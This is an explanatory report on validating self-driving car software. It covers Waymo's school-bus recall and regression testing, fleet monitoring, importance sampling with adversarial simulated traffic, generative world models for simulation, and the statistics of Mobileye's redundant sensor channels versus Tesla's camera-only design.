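| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known incident |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker's mistake |
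| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo says its own monitoring found the first incident, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. NHTSA learned from the media of an incident that happened in Atlanta on the same day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, near children who were getting off. The two incidents may be the same event. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the fault between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions caused by it.

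Incidents continued after the fix. The Austin school district reported five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, and asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving or leaving. Waymo declined, saying it believed the updated cars handled buses better than human drivers. In an e-mail to Waymo, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, mentioned 19 incidents that the district had documented before the recall. By late January, bus cameras had recorded 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reported.

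At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. The fix for the prediction fault could not have prevented this incident, which arose from the system's uncertainty about what it had detected and from the worker's wrong answer.

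In November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 because most of the incidents reported during its investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

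Most incidents came after the fix, so the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced the incident rate. Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and now drive over 4 million. They covered roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and the fix. At an average of 3 million miles a week, they would have covered about eight times as many in the year after it. Even if the incident rate had fallen by 80 per cent, most incidents would still have come after the fix.

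Waymo's own defence makes such a large early improvement less likely. The company says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). If the incidents also stopped then, those after the fix all happened within about 15 weeks, when the cars drove a little over twice as far as in the weeks before the fix. If most incidents fell in that period, the rate can't have dropped by much more than half, unless witnesses also became more likely to report them. But the absence of citations since March would be strong evidence of a later improvement. Excluding the summer holidays, the cars have probably driven about 80 million miles since then, and would have received about 50 citations at the autumn 2025 rate.

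### What an update does to earlier evidence

By July 2025, Waymo's software had driven over 100 million miles. By the company's account, none of those miles could have revealed the school-bus fault, because it appeared only with the August release. The cars, the sensors and the rule about priority vehicles were the same as before, but a change to one component had altered how another behaved. Earlier evidence does not all lose its value in such a case:

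| Earlier evidence | Its value after an update |
|---|---|
| Recorded drives and labelled images | Still useful as test inputs, but engineers must run the new software on them |
| Test results for one component | Still valid if neither the component nor its inputs have changed |
| Tests of the brakes and sensors | Still valid while the hardware and the way the software uses it are the same |
| Miles without a certain failure | Valid for the new version only with an argument that it is no worse in that respect |
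| Records of how often cars meet school buses, floods or roadworks | Still valid while the cars drive in the same places at the same times |

The second row's condition about inputs is easy to overlook. An engineer comparing the two versions might have seen no change to the rule about priority vehicles and decided not to retest it.

The argument that a new version is no worse than the last has the same form as Zhao and colleagues' argument about moving a car to a new city, and is just as sensitive to doubt. If there is a small doubt about the new version, the argument can require more extra miles of driving than the version will complete before the next one replaces it.

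Developers get most of their evidence about a new version from regression testing, which means running it on the tests that earlier versions passed. This shows whether the update has broken something the tests already cover. For learned components, developers have to compare the two versions scene by scene. Suppose an old network is right on 950 of 1,000 test scenes and a retrained one is right on 960. The average has improved, but the new network may be wrong on up to 40 scenes that the old one got right, possibly including one with a school bus.

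A regression test also needs the right criterion for passing. If a school-bus test ends when the car stops, a car passes even if it would have driven on three seconds later. SMIRK's test drives had the same weakness, because a car passed as soon as it began to brake. To find Waymo's fault, a test would have had to continue until the bus withdrew its stop arm, with the bus and surrounding traffic behaving realistically throughout.

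Restricting where and when the cars drive leaves more of the earlier evidence valid. When Waymo took its cars off freeways, its results for local roads still applied, apart from the effect of sending more trips along those roads. But a restriction works only if the company can tell when to apply it. After the flood in April, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) described the permanent remedy as still under development. The journalist Andrew Hawkins (2026) reported that Waymo paused its whole service in Atlanta and San Antonio later that month because of flooded roads.

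### Why a fix for a rare case is hard to validate

Waymo decided on the school-bus fix on 30 October and began installing it on 5 November, after what it told NHTSA was "successful validation". Road driving could have contributed little to that validation. Waymo had received 12 citations in about 18 million miles, or one every 1.5 million. The entire fleet drove about 1.7 million miles in six days, so even if every car had been using a fix that did nothing, there would have been a 32 per cent chance of no citation. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the fix had cut the rate to a tenth would have taken 45 million miles without a citation, or over five months at the fleet's pace at the time.

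Waiting that long to install the fix would have left children at risk from the old software. A quick release left less time to gather evidence on the road, so Waymo must have relied mainly on other tests, such as recorded and simulated encounters with buses. These can cover far more cases in a week than the cars will meet on the road.

The school-bus fault was frequent compared with the others. Zoox knew of only one event like the one in the smoke. If an unrepaired car fails once in every *N* miles on average, it has a 37 per cent chance (exp(−1)) of driving the next *N* miles without a failure, so a clean period as long as the one before the event is weak evidence that the repair worked. The original event cannot serve as an independent test either, because engineers develop the fix until the software handles that recording correctly. Uber's engineers similarly knew about the Tempe crash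 when they changed their software. The two collisions with the towed pickup provide two recordings, but both involve the same tow truck.

Engineers can vary the recording by changing the pickup's angle, speed or position. These variations show whether the fix works beyond the exact scene, but engineers choose them based on what they think caused the failure. After the closed-lane incidents in Phoenix, Waymo's first measures concerned its cars' awareness of freeway closures. A month later, its cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, which tested a different part of their behaviour.

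A fix can also cause new failures. According to NHTSA's copy of the June recall report, the new software gave roadworks a higher priority relative to other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Both changes make sense, but a car that gives less weight to other hazards may handle some of them worse, and one that slows down for roadworks that are not there may surprise the driver behind. Similarly, SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector removed false positives but added misses. Validating a fix therefore means testing the rare case and retesting ordinary driving, where a small increase in errors would do the most harm.

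### Monitoring as part of the safety case

Defenders of robotaxis can read the same recalls as a success. None of the eight recall reports in the table, filed up to July 2026, describes an injury caused by the recalled fault. The scooter rider's minor injuries came from riding into a stationary car. Companies found most of the faults after a harmless event or a minor collision, and could update every car within weeks, which makers of ordinary cars can seldom do. If testing before release cannot find every rare situation, a safety case has to include a plan for finding the rest, and these reports are evidence of how well that plan works.

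The dates in the reports allow a rough measurement:

| Fault | First listed event | Days until every affected car had the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen person (Zoox) | 8 May 2025 | 13 |
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 16 |
| Smoke (Zoox) | 20 June 2026 | 25 |
| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 32 |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 56 |
| Closed freeway lanes, first recall | 11 April 2026 | 79 |
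| Chains and gates | 4 December 2022 | 753 |

Some of these times overstate the exposure, because the companies restricted driving before they had a fix. Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the scooter collision and resumed them only with the new software. Other times understate the exposure, because similar incidents happened again. This applies to the two faults that took longest to fix, leaving aside chains and gates.

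Monitoring is a good defence against faults that usually cause minor events before they cause a serious one. If one in 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus injures a child, and a company finds and repairs the fault after 12 passes, the chance that a child has been hurt is about 1 per cent. If another fault causes an injury in half of the events it produces, the company will probably learn of it from an injury. Nobody can know beforehand which kind the undiscovered faults are, or infer it from the recall record, because the faults found in a fleet with few serious crashes will mostly be of the first kind.

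Releasing software to a few cars first limits the harm from a new fault but makes the fault harder to find. Waymo's August release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and the first known incident came about a week later. If 5 per cent of the fleet had used the release for four weeks, those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles. At the later citation rate, there would have been a 77 per cent chance that they received no citations.

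A company also needs a way to find events that its own software does not flag. A car that never detects a closed lane may not report that it is in one. In the January incident in Austin, the remote worker had answered the car's query, so a monitor that checked only for unanswered queries or hard braking would have missed the violation. The school buses' cameras recorded it because they did not depend on the car's perception or the remote worker's judgement. Few hazards are recorded independently in this way. Tow trucks and flooded roads, for example, are not fitted with cameras to record robotaxi violations, so the safety case for those hazards depends on what the company chooses to look for in its own recordings.

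Wilson reports that Waymo argues recall rules written for physical repairs do not suit software that changes continuously. The complaint is reasonable where a recall only records an update that every car already has. But the school-bus recall led NHTSA to compare incidents before and after a stated date, and the agency found that a completed update had not ended the problem. If a company included the same comparison in its safety case, along with the incident rate that would trigger a restriction, outsiders could check its monitoring before the regulator had to ask.

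## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Companies can use simulation to look for faults that have not yet appeared on the road, as well as to test repairs to known ones. But dangerous events are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as in real traffic, so nearly all the computing time goes to trips in which nothing happens. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create danger on purpose, then corrected the crash rate for how often the drivers did so.

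### Importance sampling

Statisticians call this correction importance sampling. Suppose that another vehicle cuts in dangerously close on one trip in a million, and that the car under test crashes in a fifth of those cases. Its true crash rate is one in 5 million trips. A tester can estimate it as follows:

1. The tester makes the cut-in happen on one trip in 100, which is 10,000 times too often.
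2. In 100,000 simulated trips, there are then about 1,000 cut-ins and 200 crashes.
3. Each crash gets a weight, which is the real probability of the cut-in divided by its probability in the simulation: 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001.
4. The weighted number of crashes is 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02. Dividing by 100,000 trips gives 0.0000002, or one in 5 million.

With ordinary sampling, 100,000 trips would probably not include a single cut-in, and 200 crashes would take a billion trips. In general, if *x* stands for everything the other vehicles do on a trip, *P*(*x*) for its real probability and *q*(*x*) for its probability in the simulation, the estimate from *n* trips is

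crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all trips that end in a crash.

This estimate is correct on average as long as the simulation can produce every situation that leads to a crash in reality. A single estimate can still be far off if the tester has concentrated on the wrong danger. Suppose the car also crashes on one trip in a million for an unrelated reason. The true rate is then six times as high, but a test of 100,000 trips would miss these crashes about nine times out of ten, and the estimate would stay at one in 5 million. About one time in ten, the test would include an unexpected crash with a weight of about 1, as much as 10,000 cut-in crashes, and the estimate would jump to about 50 times its usual value.

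### Training the adversary

Feng and colleagues built their model of normal traffic from two large collections of everyday driving data from the University of Michigan. The simulation then repeats four steps every tenth of a second:

1. The traffic model gives each nearby vehicle a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres, which are a lane change to either side and 31 levels of braking or acceleration.
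2. A formula picks out the vehicle and the manoeuvre most likely to cause a crash in the next second or so.
3. A neural network, the adversary, sets the probability of that manoeuvre. The vehicle's other manoeuvres keep their normal proportions, and all other vehicles drive normally.
4. The simulator draws a manoeuvre at random and records the ratio of its normal probability to its new one.

Multiplying these ratios over the whole trip gives the trip's weight.

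The adversary learns by trial and error, with rewards designed to make the final estimate more precise. Because crashes are so rare, it would learn nothing from most of its experience. The researchers therefore discarded every moment at which no manoeuvre could noticeably change the risk, which was over 99 per cent of the total. They also found that the estimated crash rate is too low when the adversary gathers its own training data, because it cannot learn that a manoeuvre causes crashes if it never tries it. So they collected the data with a fixed policy that tried a dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time.

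The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Environment | Ordinary simulation | With the adversary | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
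| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove among simulated vehicles. The team used simpler traffic models for these vehicles than in the pure simulations. In those two rows, the figures for ordinary simulation are the numbers of tests it would have needed.

To check the method on the two-lane highway, the researchers also ran 234 million ordinary tests. The car crashed in one in 6.3 million ordinary tests and one in 312 tests with the adversary, but after weighting, the two crash rates agreed, as did the types of crash, the speeds at impact and the near misses. However, the ordinary tests would have included only about 37 crashes, so this check could easily have missed an error of 20 per cent in the crash rate, or a larger one for a single type of crash. The adversary also gave an accurate crash rate for a second driving program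 without being retrained, which would help a developer who releases new software every few weeks.

### Finding failures without probabilities

A developer who only wants to find failures can ignore the weights. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues trained an adversary to control the eight nearest vehicles and cause as many crashes as possible. In one case, a vehicle cut in from the front right while two others closed in from behind, trapping the car. An engineer can learn from this without knowing how often it happens, by judging whether real drivers could behave like that and whether the car had a way out. Whatever its probability, a simulated pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block would have been just as useful to Uber before the Tempe crash.

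The number of failures found in this way does not measure safety. The car on the two-lane highway crashed about 20,000 times as often with the adversary as without it, although its software was the same. An unsuccessful search does not show that the car is safe either, because the adversary may have been too weak to find failures. A safety case that cites a failure rate therefore needs the weights, which are only as good as the assumed probabilities of what other road users do.

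### Errors in the traffic model

If dangerous cut-ins happen on four trips in a million instead of the assumed one, the true crash rate in the worked example is one in 1.25 million, but the calculation still gives one in 5 million. Running more simulations would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct the mistaken cut-in rate. Errors can also multiply. If a crash requires five manoeuvres in a row and the model underestimates the probability of each by a factor of 1.2, its rate for that crash is too low by a factor of about 2.5.

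If the traffic model gives a situation a probability of zero, crashes in that situation have zero weight and add nothing to the estimated crash rate. For example, an adversary with more freedom than the traffic model might produce crashes in which the car hits people pushing bicycles across the road, but the estimate would not include them. Feng and colleagues modelled only other vehicles and the shape of the road, so their estimates leave out risks from weather and pedestrians. They suggest that developers could extend the method to weather by collecting enough data on it.

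Comparing the results with ordinary simulation cannot reveal errors in the traffic model, because both use the same one. A better check would be to replace the car under test with one driven by a simulated human and see whether it crashes as often as human-driven cars do on real roads.

The collision rate in a simulator can depend heavily on how the other drivers behave. In *Apollo World* (2026), Baidu, the Chinese company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, describes simulated drivers that it can make more cautious or more aggressive. In a set of busy scenes, the rate of collisions with the robotaxi was 2.1 per cent with the most cautious drivers, 3.8 per cent at the default setting and 15.6 per cent with the most aggressive. Anyone who reports a collision rate from such a simulator therefore has to show which setting matches real traffic.

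Baidu also trained its simulated drivers to avoid collisions, which cut their collisions with the robotaxi in normal scenes from 0.32 to 0.07 per cent. The training removes crashes that happen only because a simulated driver is unrealistically clumsy, but it may also remove some of the carelessness of real drivers. In one set of recorded conflicts, the robotaxi collided every time when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, but 94 per cent of those collisions disappeared when the other vehicles could react. Some of that safety came from the other drivers' reactions, and a pass rate alone does not show how much.

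### Simulating what the sensors record

The Lincoln on the test tracks received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so the experiment tested how the car planned its movements but not how it perceived its surroundings. A simulator that gives the planning software a perfect list of objects could not have reproduced the changing classifications in the Tempe crash. To test perception, a simulator has to generate the camera images and lidar measurements that the scene would produce, including reflections, glare and missing laser returns. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception.

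An inaccurate simulator can create false confidence if its scenes are easier than real ones, and false alarms if the car fails because of flaws in the simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 of them reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both the similarity of the images and the behaviour of the car, and even these do not necessarily show that a particular flaw in the images changes the result of a test.

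Simulated camera images can vary widely in how closely they match real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared the two on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Pure simulation scored 0.21, and mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual elements, scored 0.93. Mixed reality also reduced the lidar error by over 60 per cent. The obstacles were less than 2 metres away, so these figures may not apply at the distances that matter on a road.

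Similar-looking images do not always affect a network similarly. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used ten image generators to make synthetic versions of 96 street photographs from KITTI. Three networks then processed the real and synthetic images, one to choose a steering angle, one to find the drivable area and one to find the lane lines. With the basic generator, the drivable areas the network found in the real and synthetic images had an average overlap (IoU) of only 0.38. The best agreement, 0.58, came from a generator whose pictures looked so wrong that the researchers classed it as a failure.

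The researchers also examined whether the networks relied on the same parts of each photograph and its synthetic version. They made the smallest change to each image that shifted the network's output by a set amount, then mapped the changed pixels. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (15 per cent), the synthetic image looked right and led to a similar output, but the maps were very different. A network might, for example, find the road by its edges in the photograph and by an artefact in the sky in the synthetic version. Its success in simulation would then be poor evidence of how it would perform on real roads. The test ranks the images against each other, so the 15 per cent is not an absolute rate. A second way of making the maps gave a different ranking of the generators for two of the three networks.

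Other recent results are much closer to reality. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) ran the same planning software on real camera frames and on versions of them produced by a generative simulator. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0 per cent of frames. That may be good enough for comparing two versions of the software in everyday traffic. But the planner makes a new plan about every half-second, so if those frames are typical, the simulator would change a go-or-stop decision about once a minute. Most of these changes are probably harmless, but a simulator with that error rate cannot by itself confirm that a car makes a dangerous decision only once in a million miles.

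Baidu compared generated lidar measurements with recordings of 200 scenes kept out of training. Points from the fast version of its generator, needed for live simulation, were about 33 centimetres from the recorded ones by a standard measure of distance between point clouds. Points from the slower version were 28 centimetres away. Most laser returns come from the road, buildings and large vehicles, so an average over the whole scene would barely change if a distant pedestrian's legs were missing.

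### Generated worlds

Baidu's simulator is a world model, a network that learns from recordings how scenes develop and then generates new ones in response to the car's actions. In older simulators, someone had to build every street and object by hand, which is one reason SMIRK's test road was so empty. A world model can produce an unusual scene from a written description. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced one that generates both camera and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that learned from a huge collection of videos, so it can depict things Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

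Scenes like these could provide the first evidence about conditions missing from Waymo's driving record, such as snow. However, The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The incident behind the flood recall happened two months after the announcement, and Waymo has not said whether it had simulated anything similar. The flooded cul-de-sac at least shows that a developer able to generate a kind of hazard may not have tested the speeds, depths and road types at which the car fails.

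Developers often judge world models by how realistic their videos look. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes generated scenes in which the carmaker Xiaomi tests its driving software. The paper reports image and video quality scores on 150 public scenes. These scores compare the general appearance of generated and real footage, but they do not measure whether the scene changes correctly when the car brakes or swerves.

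*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties in two published world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Each model received a driving command, such as a left curve, and another network identified the manoeuvre in the generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
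| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre (12.5% by chance) | 33% | 54% |
| Average error in the car's path | 4.6 m | 2.4 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more realistic than Epona's, but Epona followed commands much better. Both handled starting and stopping poorly. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 2.6 seconds to stop from 40 mph, so Vista's simulated path would typically be off by more than half a lane before then.

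This weakness is worse for rare failures because world models learn mostly from recordings of normal driving, which contain few emergency manoeuvres. When the car under test swerves hard, the model must predict what happens next from very little relevant data, and there is no recording of that exact situation to check the prediction against. Oefinger and colleagues propose several levels of evidence that a world model should meet before its results count towards a safety case. The model must respond to the car's actions, have stated limits on the conditions and length of time for which it is accurate, and reject tests outside those limits. Its developers must be able to distinguish its failures from the car's and, at the highest level, show that results in the simulator match results on real roads. The researchers have so far measured only parts of the lower levels.

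Without that evidence, a crash in a generated world is hard to interpret. In *WorldLens* (2025), a trained planner drove inside the worlds of several generators. It completed only a small part of its routes and often collided or drifted off the road, although its plans had looked much better when its actions did not affect the scene. The generators probably caused many of those crashes. Newer generators may do better, but any single crash could still be the result of a generator error until someone reproduces it with a real vehicle. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) followed 9,726 simulated scenarios with a limited set of real-vehicle tests, in which perception got worse broadly as the simulation had predicted.

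Companies that have recalled software could also test their simulators by running the faulty version and checking whether it fails again. If Waymo's software from August 2025 drives past simulated school buses and the repaired version waits, that is good evidence that the simulator reproduces what matters for this fault. It is weaker evidence that the simulator would reproduce other faults, since engineers may have adjusted it with the known one in mind.

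### Choosing which rare cases to simulate

Developers with a simulator that can generate almost anything must still decide what to generate. Lists of difficult situations can be incomplete or wrong for a particular car. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, note that one such list treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some cars on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams. They instead propose calling a situation a rare case if the probability of its image and label, judged by the training data, is close to zero. Either the scene contains an unfamiliar object, such as an aeroplane on the road, or the whole image is unfamiliar, as in snow.

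Developers can estimate how unfamiliar an image is to a network without listing situations beforehand. In one study, researchers passed each image through a network and measured how far its internal features were from those of the training images. For a network trained on clear-weather scenes from Cityscapes, this method recognised most other kinds of driving images as unfamiliar almost perfectly, including real images of rain, snow, fog and night. Artificial fog was harder to detect. Given one foggy and one clear image, the method rated the foggy one as more unusual 68 per cent of the time in light fog and 98.5 per cent in thick fog. In this experiment, networks also performed worse on the less familiar images. One network's accuracy score for labelling the parts of the scene was 75.8 in light fog and 68.5 in thick fog.

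By this definition, adding examples of a situation to the training data means that it is no longer a rare case. That gives developers a clear goal, but the network may still perform badly on the new examples. The definition also ignores how often a situation occurs on the road and how dangerous it is, which a developer with limited time has to consider:

| Situation | Rare in the training data? | Frequency on the road | Value of simulating it |
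|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | Yes | Almost never | Low, since it hardly affects the crash rate |
| Snow, for a fleet trained in Phoenix | Yes | Every winter in a northern city | High before moving there |
| Light fog | Only slightly | Common | Low if accuracy hardly changes |
| Child stepping out from behind a parked car | No | Common | High, since there is little time to react |

Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the last row. They describe such scenes as risky but familiar, and say that the car has to drive more cautiously in them. Zimmermann and colleagues found something similar for perception, where monitors for unfamiliar images hardly helped to find overlooked people.

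Data density is therefore a reasonable way to choose some scenes, especially before a car moves to a new city or climate, but it would have missed at least one of the recalled faults. Waymo's cars stopped correctly for school buses before the August 2025 update, so their training data presumably contained many school buses. A search limited to unfamiliar scenes would have been unlikely to include one.

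## Separate sensing channels: Mobileye's argument and Tesla's cameras

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, wants to reduce test driving by splitting perception into two channels, one that uses only cameras and one that uses only radar and lidar. If the channels fail independently, they will very rarely both miss the same object, so the developer can test each one to a lower standard than the whole system must meet. Tesla, by contrast, began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. NHTSA is investigating crashes of these cars in glare, fog and dust.

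### Multiplying two modest failure rates

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua estimate that human driving causes one death per million hours. They assume that society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer, so Mobileye's target is one death per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and they point out that changing a single line of planning code would mean driving those miles again. Their human figure is one death every 30 million miles, about three times the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The target is therefore about 330 times safer than American drivers, which is still far beyond what anyone could show by test driving.

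For perception, they propose having at least two independent subsystems detect every object, and testing each subsystem on recorded drives. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough. Spencer reported in *Intel outlines AV limits of perception* (2021) that Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, was still using the factor of 1,000.

Many developers combine the signals from all their sensors early and build a single list of objects from them. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a design with two separate channels, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything that matters and build its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye built a separate development car for each channel, which drives on that channel alone. The production car has both, with the cameras as the main channel.

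Mobileye's example uses a failure rate of one error in 30,000 hours for each channel, according to a news article that MacSurfer reproduces. Multiplying 30,000 by 30,000 gives one joint error in about 900 million hours. By the mileage formula, showing that joint rate directly with 95 per cent confidence would take 2.7 billion hours without an error. Showing the rate for each channel takes 90,000 error-free hours, or about 110,000 if the 95 per cent confidence has to cover both channels together, and the same recordings can be used to test both.

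This calculation counts any two errors in the same hour as a joint failure, although a car is in danger only if the errors overlap and concern the same object. The calculation is therefore cautious, as long as the channels are independent. If each error lasted one second, independent errors would overlap about once in 1.6 trillion hours.

The multiplication also assumes that the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle. The false alarms then add up, so if each channel raises one false alarm every 30,000 hours, the car brakes for nothing once every 15,000 hours. A car that brakes only when both channels agree has very few false alarms but twice as many misses as a single channel. SMIRK worked this way, braking only when its radar, camera network and out-of-distribution detector all agreed. If a car has three channels and brakes when any two agree, both kinds of error become rare,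 but the developer has to build a third channel that can drive the car.

### Why separate systems fail together

Mobileye argues that dividing the channels by type of sensor increases their independence, so that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' chances. Small departures from independence have a large effect. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, give the formula for two systems that each fail with a small probability *p*:

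joint failure rate ≈ *p*² + ρ*p*

Here ρ is the correlation between the channels' failures. If *p* is 0.0001 and the channels are independent, the joint rate is 0.00000001. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is about 0.000001, or a hundred times higher. At that correlation, when one channel fails, the other fails too in about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 0.01 per cent for independent channels.

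The same formula, applied to Mobileye's example, gives:

| Correlation | One joint error every |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 million hours |
| 0.0001 | 225 million hours |
| 0.001 | 29 million hours |
| 0.01 | 3 million hours |
| 0.6 | 50,000 hours |

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 why some correlation is to be expected. They studied software that several teams write separately from the same specification, in the hope that the versions will not share mistakes. Some inputs are harder than others, and each team is more likely to get the hard ones wrong, even if the teams never speak to each other. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the joint failure rate is *p*² plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs, so it exceeds *p*² unless every input is equally hard.

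For example, suppose that 1 per cent of driving situations are hard, and that each channel fails in 1 per cent of those and never in the others. Each channel's overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Within the hard situations, the channels fail independently, so both fail in 0.01 per cent of them. Over all driving, the joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001. This is a hundred times the rate if failures were independent over all driving, the same increase as before, even though neither channel affects the other.

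According to Mobileye, Shashua has compared having two channels to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, and asked how likely both are to crash at the same moment. The phones seldom crash together, but a shared cause can still affect both, as when a tunnel blocks their signals.

Mobileye's best reply is that different situations are hard for different sensors. Low sun can blind a camera but doesn't affect radar. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to such cases in 1989 and showed that systems built by different methods can even fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the camera channel failed only in glare and the other channel only in heavy spray, and those conditions never occurred together, the channels would never fail together.

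The benefit of separate channels depends on how many hard situations they share. If half the situations that are hard for the cameras are also hard for radar and lidar, the joint rate in the example falls only by half, to 50 times the independent rate. Some situations are probably hard for every sensor. A parked van hides a child from cameras, lidar and most radar. Heavy rain degrades both camera images and lidar returns. A flat piece of debris looks small in an image and reflects little of a radar beam.

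### Measured correlations

To measure how often image networks fail together, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the photographs. Giving them separate training images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.66. Using a different network design or method of setting the initial weights made almost no difference.

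Networks trained on separate images each misclassified about 10 per cent of the letters. If their errors had been independent, two networks would both have been wrong on 1.1 per cent of the letters, but the correlation of 0.58 between their errors implies about 6.5 per cent.

The researchers also checked whether difficulty alone explained the shared errors by sorting the images into eight groups according to how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation was still between 0.23 and 0.45. In the groups where the networks were most confident, it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. Incorrect labels may account for some of these cases, but a developer cannot assume that setting the hard images apart makes the networks' failures independent.

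Researchers imitated different sensors by showing neural networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This lowered the correlation between the networks' errors more than the other methods did, but still left it too high for the savings that redundancy promises. Penalising shared errors during training reduced the average correlation to zero, but made the individual networks less accurate.

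These were toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Two views of a digit are both images, whereas a radar and a camera measure different physical properties, so the correlation between real sensor channels could be far below 0.58. But it would have to be thousands of times lower for Mobileye's multiplication to be even approximately correct.

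They also calculated how much labelled data a developer would need to show that a car's perception is safe enough. The table uses their most favourable assumptions, which are that the car is ten times safer than German drivers and that labellers earn the German minimum wage. The last two costs follow from their price per image.

| Design | Labelled images | Cost of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| One system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
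| Two systems, independent | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two systems, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

The second row is feasible, but a developer who relies on it has to prove that the correlation is close to zero. Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Joint failures are the only direct evidence of correlation, and if the channels are nearly independent, joint failures are as rare as failures of the whole system.

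### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that adding a second kind of sensor can make a car less safe. If radar and cameras give conflicting readings, the software has to choose between them, and Musk considers this ambiguity riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal. This account comes from *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese article based on public information, so the details are uncertain.

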